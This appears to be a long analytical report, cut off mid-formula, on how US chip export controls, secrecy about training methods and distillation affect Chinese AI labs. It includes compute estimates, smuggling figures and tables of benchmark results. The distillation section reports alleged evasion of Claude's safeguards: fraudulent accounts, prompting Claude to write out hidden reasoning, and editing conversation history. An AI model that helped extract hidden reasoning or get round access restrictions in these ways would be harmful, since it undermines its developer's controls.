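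A small academic team did something similar with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's unveiling in late 2020, the team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. They trained it on 64 V100 GPUs for four weeks. It scored 80.3 percent on one measure from the field's main competition, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, so the outline was enough to match most of AlphaFold 2's performance on that measure. DeepMind published its full description of AlphaFold 2 on the same day the team published theirs of RoseTTAFold.

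Both cases come from a list of successes. A lab that tried to rebuild a secret method and failed would rarely announce it, so the typical delay is probably longer than in these two cases.

Ho doubts that spillovers of this kind can offset a tenfold difference in compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for its own training run, and the leader would move on in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that copying has not made experiments unnecessary. Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in the same accounts, expecting followers to devote a larger share of research compute to final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share was larger, but Z.ai's was barely larger, and they call the result inconclusive.

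Economists have measured spillovers in other industries. One estimate Ho cites is that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, but an effect of that size does little to suggest that a firm can rely on its rivals' research instead of doing its own.

### What secrecy is worth

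Leading labs used to publish more about how they built their models. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information. Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to the commercial value of the methods and to concern about misuse. They write that improvements therefore stay concentrated at the leading labs until someone leaks them or discovers them independently.

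A rough calculation shows how much such a delay costs a follower. Suppose better methods raise efficiency 1.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for small-scale training, and the follower gets each one seven months late:

follower's handicap = 1.5^(7/12) ≈ 1.27

A tenfold gap in chips is then effectively a gap of almost 13-fold. At the faster rate of 2.5-fold a year, the handicap is 1.7 and the effective gap is 17-fold. The true figure is probably closer to 13, since much of the frontier's faster progress came from using old methods in larger runs.

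Full publication would remove the handicap, but the gap would still be ten. Secrecy can make a chip shortage worse for followers, but ending it would not make up for the missing chips. The leaders would also have less reason to pay for expensive experiments if every rival could use the results immediately. Secrecy about training also does little to stop rivals from learning from a model's answers.

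### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A firm that is behind can also distill a leading competitor's model by sending it questions and training on the replies. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

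Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of distillation in November 2024, two months after the o1 preview. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

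DeepSeek's experiments with R1 give the best public evidence of how well distillation works. The company trained smaller Qwen models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
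| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent of its score on GPQA. The smallest student did not do much better on GPQA than guessing, which gives 25 percent. The two smallest students started from Qwen models with extra training in mathematics, which may partly explain why their MATH scores held up.

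Distillation itself needed little compute. The examples come to about 4 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight H100s could do this in a little over three days, for about $1,800 at late November rental prices.

But the student was already a strong model. Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on that many tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3, the base model for R1. Distillation added reasoning skills with little extra compute, but it still relied on that pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter student took only about a fifth as much pretraining compute, and its performance loss outside mathematics was large.

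Ho also considers broader tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the minis are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

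Ho tentatively guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. A threefold saving for the follower alone, as in the earlier example, would fit that guess. Unlike a published method, distillation favors the follower, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from.

Distillation, which trains a follower's model on the answers of a leader's model, has limits that more data won't remove. A follower that learns only from those answers cannot overtake the leader. Reasoning that works across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well, so the follower still needs chips for that. The leader can also keep its best model private or choose who may use it.

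### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month, saying DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

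Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, a follower can start to gain from some of a leader's progress within a day of release, far sooner than through any published method. Anthropic also says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would partly undo the decision to hide that reasoning.

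Ho takes a figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange from the researcher Nathan Lambert. At that rate, even 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as in DeepSeek's experiment. Lambert thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how many of them MiniMax used or how much they helped.

Anthropic reported larger numbers in September. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to WDEZ. CyberScoop reports that it accused seven labs in all, including Xiaomi and Z.ai. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) gives Moonshot's total for the same months as more than 23 million, and DeepSeek's as more than 12.1 million in 14 days of July.

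Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If the allegation is true, tests of Moonshot's online service could make its model look closer to the frontier than it is. Outsiders can avoid this problem by running the published weights on their own hardware.

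Moonshot declined to comment on the September claims, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. In July, after White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology for Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, by his count the time between the public releases of Anthropic's Fable 5 and K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the accusation and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

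Xian's reply doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of Claude models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is too short for a whole training run but long enough to add distilled examples at the end of one, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation as baseless and said that many American companies also distil Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The statement named none of these companies. If they do, the gains even from distillation are less one-sided than they appear, although a leading firm has less to learn from a weaker model.

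Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and supports limits on chip exports to China. It says it identified the labs from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but outsiders can't check most of this. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

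Anthropic has since made distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October change that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning. In November, Z.ai missed the planned release date of its next large model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

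A single anonymous account of one late model is weak evidence, but it fits Ho's view that followers gain from distillation and that leaders can limit it. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, the same month. The company says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, Z.ai could still make progress without distillation.

### Measuring adoption

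Release dates show roughly when a method reached a finished model. To find out who gains when methods spread, researchers would need earlier dates for each method: when its inventors first used it, when they disclosed it, and when each rival first tested it and first used it in a final training run. They would also need to know how much compute each rival used to get the method working and what saving that rival measured at its own scale.

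Records of when labs adopt each other's methods would have to cover both leaders copying followers and followers copying leaders. If, for example, followers take eight months to adopt leaders' methods and leaders take only two to adopt followers' methods, publication may favour the leaders even when every paper is free to read. The records would also have to include methods that rivals tried and dropped, because a list of famous successes makes copying look quick and reliable. Labs could give the adoption dates to an outside body that published only averages, without revealing the methods.

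Distillation needs a different test, since a lab can use a teacher's answers without adopting any method. A lab could train two models with the same design and total compute, give only one of them the teacher's answers, and compare them on new questions from many fields. Training both at 10^23 FLOP each would take about 160,000 GPU-hours and cost about $470,000 at late November rental prices. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the saving is closer to threefold or tenfold, and whether it shrinks as the student approaches the teacher.

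The tighter safeguards of late 2026 allow an easier test of how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the American official believes, labs that relied on it should now fall behind similar labs that did not. However, the safeguards have been in force only since October, and on 19 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. If a Chinese model is delayed after that date, the cause could be reduced access to Claude's answers, a shortage of chips, or both.

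## What chip export controls have done to Chinese AI labs

The November limits on overseas data centres extend a policy that began in October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy is the closest thing to an experiment in withholding chips from research teams, because the US government chose the affected labs by nationality, regardless of the quality of their research. It is still a poor experiment, because the rules covered every lab in China and left no similar Chinese lab with unrestricted access for comparison. Buyers also stocked up before new limits took effect, and many restricted chips reached China anyway.

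### What Nvidia could sell to China

The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower links. In October 2023 the US government restricted these too, and set a much stricter limit on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every chip available to Chinese companies, estimates Nvidia's legal sales as follows.

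| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The A800 and H800 supplied China with about 155,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Over the next 18 months, the H20 and a similar AMD chip supplied about 245,000, or 163,000 a year. Annual legal supply therefore stayed almost level, while OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

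These figures understate how well Chinese companies could run finished models, because the 2023 rules restricted training much more than inference. Generating text depends mainly on memory speed, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users. For inference, 1.5 million H20s could do the work of roughly as many H100s.

Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again, but by then Beijing had its own reasons to discourage them. In September, China's internet regulator told leading technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. Beijing also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres late that year.

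The more powerful H200 met similar obstacles. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia was starting production for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count because the orders were unconfirmed and in "regulatory limbo". In November 2026, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia computing rented abroad and Nvidia cards that comply with the rules were both running short.

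### The limits on renting abroad

Until 2026 a Chinese company could avoid the sales rules by using chips in another country. On 31 May that year, Washington began to require licences for purchases by Chinese-owned firms wherever they were located, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the venture investor Wing. These firms could still rent chips from foreign owners. In early November Nvidia began telling data centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff passed on the rule orally, and it applied only to new contracts.

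The American government went further on 19 November. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to align remote access with the existing limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number:

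H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit restricts large experiments most. In a month, 760 H100s could run almost 700 small tests of 10^21 FLOP, but repeating DeepSeek V3's final training run on them would take five months. A lab could rent chips in several data centres, but a large training run would need a network linking them into one system, and the rule adds linked sites together.

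Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Within a week, some sellers went further than the law and refused to supply GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

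### How much computing Chinese companies had

ChinaTalk's count, which runs to about the end of 2025, shows how much the sales rules had missed.

| Source of computing | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
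| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Smuggling and overseas rental account for just over half of the total. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing needed to train and serve China's models, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. If the figure is right, all of China's companies together had only about 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI.

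The 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 14 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Other estimates of China's share differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese firms' share at just over 5 percent and falling at the end of 2025, but excludes smuggled and rented chips. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips.

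The smuggling estimates are the most easily changed by new evidence. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of one case, in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade records give some independent support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

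The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, making up a tenth of the training capacity the country acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a small number for a country, but an academic team typically works with about four GPUs.

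The amount of rented computing is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be available after American labs take their share, so it is not evidence that China rented nearly that much.

Distance should not prevent Chinese labs from doing large training runs in foreign data centres, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre and the lab needs to deliver the training text only once. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are practical, citing the delay in sending data to and from China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese company that trained in Malaysia by carrying its data there. The company first rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, then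 had to register locally to avoid scrutiny. Renting abroad took time and money, but the company was still able to train.

Prices suggest that access became harder in late 2026. Downing reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million by early November. Racks vary in size, so this figure doesn't show the markup, but the price was rising while rents elsewhere were falling. After the 19 November rule, owners offered thousands of B300s for resale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and rents for the chip fell about 7 percent in a month. If smuggling were easy, traders would buy the surplus abroad and sell it in China until prices converged. Only a few weeks have passed, which is too little time to tell whether that will happen.

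### Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI estimates their combined computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's and half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Huawei's newest Ascend chip, the 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, down from about three quarters for the older 910C. Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's processors from TSMC, but now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose less mature process produces more defects. Smaller processors are less likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank the 950's to get more working chips from each wafer.

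High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity, and 430,000 to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips. Wing similarly estimates enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips like the 910C. Once the stockpiles run out, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

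Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its planned systems join 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Smaller Chinese chipmakers add little for now. Iluvatar CoreX reports that its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026), but the company had shipped only about 53,000 chips of all kinds by mid-2025, equal to fewer than 10,000 H100s.

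Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, is an example of what these limits mean for a lab. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and matched each building with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

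At 35 percent utilisation, 81,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks. Colossus 2 would take three days. On paper, Horinger is therefore big enough for a frontier-scale final run, but a lab using it that way would have no computing capacity left there for experiments. The run may also take longer than six weeks on Huawei's chips, because their software is less mature and leaves more of their speed unused.

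China is held back by a shortage of chips, not of electricity or buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of its data centres at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Those figures cover data centres of every kind, but the gap in AI chips is clearly wider, since China has more than two fifths of American capacity and a far smaller share of the chips.

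So far, Chinese labs have used domestic chips mostly for inference. Wu and colleagues studied job advertisements and found that ByteDance was hiring engineers to speed up inference on Nvidia GPUs and, for another role, preferred candidates who knew Huawei's chips. They concluded that labs rarely pretrain large models on Chinese hardware. Z.ai did train its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, but at 16 billion parameters the model is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives unstable and badly documented software as one reason developers prefer Western chips for training.

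Huawei's chips compete better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them. Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the best Ascend 950, but the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, assuming Epoch AI's prices of about $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek did not say what share of the total traffic they handled. V4.1-Flash reads and stores unusually little data for each token, which suits chips with slow memory.

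Serving customers on Huawei's Ascend chips can help research even if no researcher trains on them. A lab that uses half its Nvidia GPUs to serve customers and the other half for research would double its research computing by moving all of the customer work to Ascends.

### What the shortage does to the labs' work

Leaders of Chinese labs have described the chip shortage as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customer demand used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to next-generation research. Such demand can be very large, as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users.

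In April 2026, Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, a leader of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". His remark carries some weight because an executive of a newly listed company has good reason to tell investors the opposite. But he could also have been pleading for government support, and he doesn't say in the quoted remark how much of the gap comes from chips.

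Clear cases of export controls delaying a model are rare. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the anonymous explanation was partly that safeguards against distillation had tightened. DeepSeek charges about twice as much for V4-Pro at some hours as at others, which suggests it runs short of chips when demand is high. But Anthropic, which faced no export controls, also tightened its usage limits at peak times in 2026. Rationing alone therefore doesn't show that export controls caused a lab's chip shortage.

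### How far behind Chinese models are

The most quoted measure shows the best American model slightly ahead of the best Chinese one. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023, according to the website *US vs China*. The site cites Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The two figures may not come from the same tests, since the older one is a range and the newer one is a single number.

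A gap of a few points can also hide a large difference between models, as the close votes between GPT-5 and its "mini" version showed. Tests on which every good model scores near the maximum have the same weakness.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests still separate the best models when easier ones no longer do. In April 2026 it showed Chinese models trailing the American frontier, but not by much. Anson Ho tentatively suggested that this was because the difference in compute hadn't changed much either. The difference in training compute had grown somewhat, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the models with the most training compute were not always the best.

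DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro lags by three to six months. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute alone would produce a 12-month lag, while a lag of three to six months corresponds to a gap of only 1.8- to 3.2-fold. On these rough numbers, better methods, distillation or more chips than outsiders know about could have made up for a three- to sixfold shortage, or the lag could be longer than DeepSeek thinks.

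The gap also varies by type of model. Everlyn and colleagues consider ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator in the world, which would mean China leads in at least one field despite the controls.

### Whether the controls slowed these labs

Supporters of the controls point to the gap in hardware. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei is falling further behind because it hasn't been able to overcome export controls. It put the best American chips about five times ahead of Huawei's best and projected a seventeenfold difference by 2027. Strong evidence shows that the controls reduced China's supply of chips, but it doesn't show how much better Chinese models would have been with more chips.

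No Chinese lab has been able to buy chips freely, so there is no direct comparison to show how much the export controls matter. For the smaller companies, lack of money may account for much of the gap with US labs. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for about 8,000 H100s running all year, so the company could not have afforded a frontier cluster even without export controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

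Unlike the start-ups, ByteDance and Alibaba have the money to buy the chips they want. ByteDance was behind the largest overseas cluster in ChinaTalk's estimate, in the Malaysian state of Johor. A company does not usually go to that trouble if it can buy what it needs at home. The controls have therefore probably held back research at these two firms more than at the start-ups, whose budgets would have limited them anyway.

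The Chinese government is also responsible for some of the shortage. A Chinese lab that lacked Nvidia chips after September 2025 may have been following Beijing's orders not to buy them. Attributing the whole shortage to US export controls therefore overstates their effect.

### Whether they produced better methods and chips

Critics expect the controls to strengthen the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a future in which customers trust local suppliers, developers depend on Chinese software and the industry has completed its "de-Nvidia-fication". It also cites a report that Huawei had three new chip factories under construction. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

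The change in market share came partly from a pause in Nvidia's official exports, and is a poor measure of total supply. A lab that replaces 100 Nvidia chips with 100 weaker Chinese ones is more independent but has less computing power. Foreign parts were also important to Huawei's growth. Chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory make up about a third of its 2026 production by number, and about two fifths by computing power. Still, Chinese chipmakers gained a large protected market, and their customers gained a reason to fix software they would otherwise have avoided. These gains could matter more after 2030 than they do now.

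The controls' effect on training methods is harder to see. DeepSeek might have developed some of V3's methods anyway, and there is no similar lab with plenty of chips to compare it with.

Barnett infers from his catalogue of training methods that hardware limits are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much. Chinese labs have fit this prediction so far by continuing to publish methods that others adopt. But China is a weak test because its companies had millions of H100-equivalents between them, so the controls never came close to imposing the small caps that Barnett examined. The controls mainly restrict testing methods at full size and training the final model, which his count leaves out.

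Even if Barnett is right, the controls could still keep Chinese models behind, because equally fast progress in methods on both sides would leave the compute gap unchanged. Ho adds that labs with more compute can run more copies of the best AI models to help with their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

### Whether leaks and distillation hid the effect

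The controls may have had little visible effect because Chinese labs found other ways to get chips and improve their models. Smuggled and rented chips made up over half of ChinaTalk's total. Without them, Chinese companies would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone. Distillation could also supply some of the improvement that the labs' own experiments did not. Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold, which would be about enough to explain DeepSeek's short lag.

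That agreement is suggestive, but both figures are imprecise. The explanation also has to account for progress that distillation can't easily provide, such as new network designs and a leading video model. Labs outside China distil too, so the effect of the controls would be only the extra distillation that Chinese labs did because they lacked chips, which nobody has measured. It is also unclear how much of the smuggled hardware works in large clusters, since Nvidia would not repair it.

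Because some restricted chips still reach Chinese labs, the controls have less effect than they would if fully enforced. The small capability gap of 2025 and early 2026 therefore can't show what would happen to labs that lost access to those chips.

### What to watch after February 2027

The 90-day deadline should affect Chinese labs unequally, which makes it a better test than anything since 2022. Labs that relied on data centres in Southeast Asia could lose much of their training capacity, while those with their own chips in China would lose little. Researchers could pair labs whose models scored about the same before November 2026 but which used overseas chips to different degrees, then compare the size and quality of their later models.

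Researchers would need to know each new model's training compute and how its published weights score on fresh, private tests. If the labs that lost the most chips train smaller models and fall behind the labs they are paired with, the controls slow research. If they train with less compute but keep up, either they have found better methods because chips are scarce, or they are getting more help from other labs.

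In October, Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, so researchers can separate the effects of distillation from those of efficiency by comparing labs that had used Claude heavily with labs that had not. A lab that depended on Claude's answers should lose the most ground in the subjects it had copied, even if its chip supply did not change. A lab that had found better methods should keep its advantage when it trains on other data.

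Models released in the first half of 2027 may still reflect chips rented in 2026, because labs can finish training runs they have already started and new runs take months. Black-market prices will show sooner whether the rule is working. If B300s remain much more expensive in China than abroad, smugglers are not replacing the lost capacity. If the price gap closes because the chips are getting through, a steady capability gap would again be little evidence of how a real shortage affects labs.

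## How much a slower supply of chips would slow AI progress

Export controls hold back one country's labs, but those labs can still copy advances made by better-supplied labs elsewhere. If chips became scarcer everywhere, the most advanced models would also improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown would depend on how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency are growing now, and on whether efficiency would keep growing at the same rate with fewer chips.

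### How fast compute has grown

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language model training runs | 5-fold (90 percent interval 4 to 6) | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| World's stock of AI chips, by computing power | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |

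The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips, which is possible only while a few labs take a growing share of it. Sales growth has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

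The 2026 figure for training runs is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute after 2024, because the leading labs no longer publish it. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Peak speed also doesn't measure how much useful work chips do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models for AI agents) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better software and faster memory are the likely reasons, since long agent tasks depend heavily on memory. This gain helps labs whose researchers rely on agents, but training may not have become more efficient at the same rate.

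### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

Estimates of efficiency growth vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues collected several, including a tenfold yearly rate from Anson Ho's 2026 work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | Pretraining |
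| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5-fold | Pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | Pretraining and later training |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | Pretraining and later training |

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range that reaches 60-fold.

The estimates differ partly because the lower ones cover only pretraining, while labs have also improved models greatly through reinforcement learning and other later training. The studies also measure capability differently. Some track the loss on ordinary text, and others track success at tasks, which can jump when a model learns to use tools. The loss GPT-2 reached in 2019 is a fixed and easy target, and Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms had cut the training time needed to reach it 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

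Each estimate is also imprecise. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much effective compute must have grown to explain the improvement in AI agents, then subtracted the growth in physical compute. An error in either number affects the result, and their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

### Reaching 1,000 times today's effective compute

If both growth rates stay constant, the time needed to multiply effective compute by 1,000 is:

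years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(compute growth × efficiency growth)

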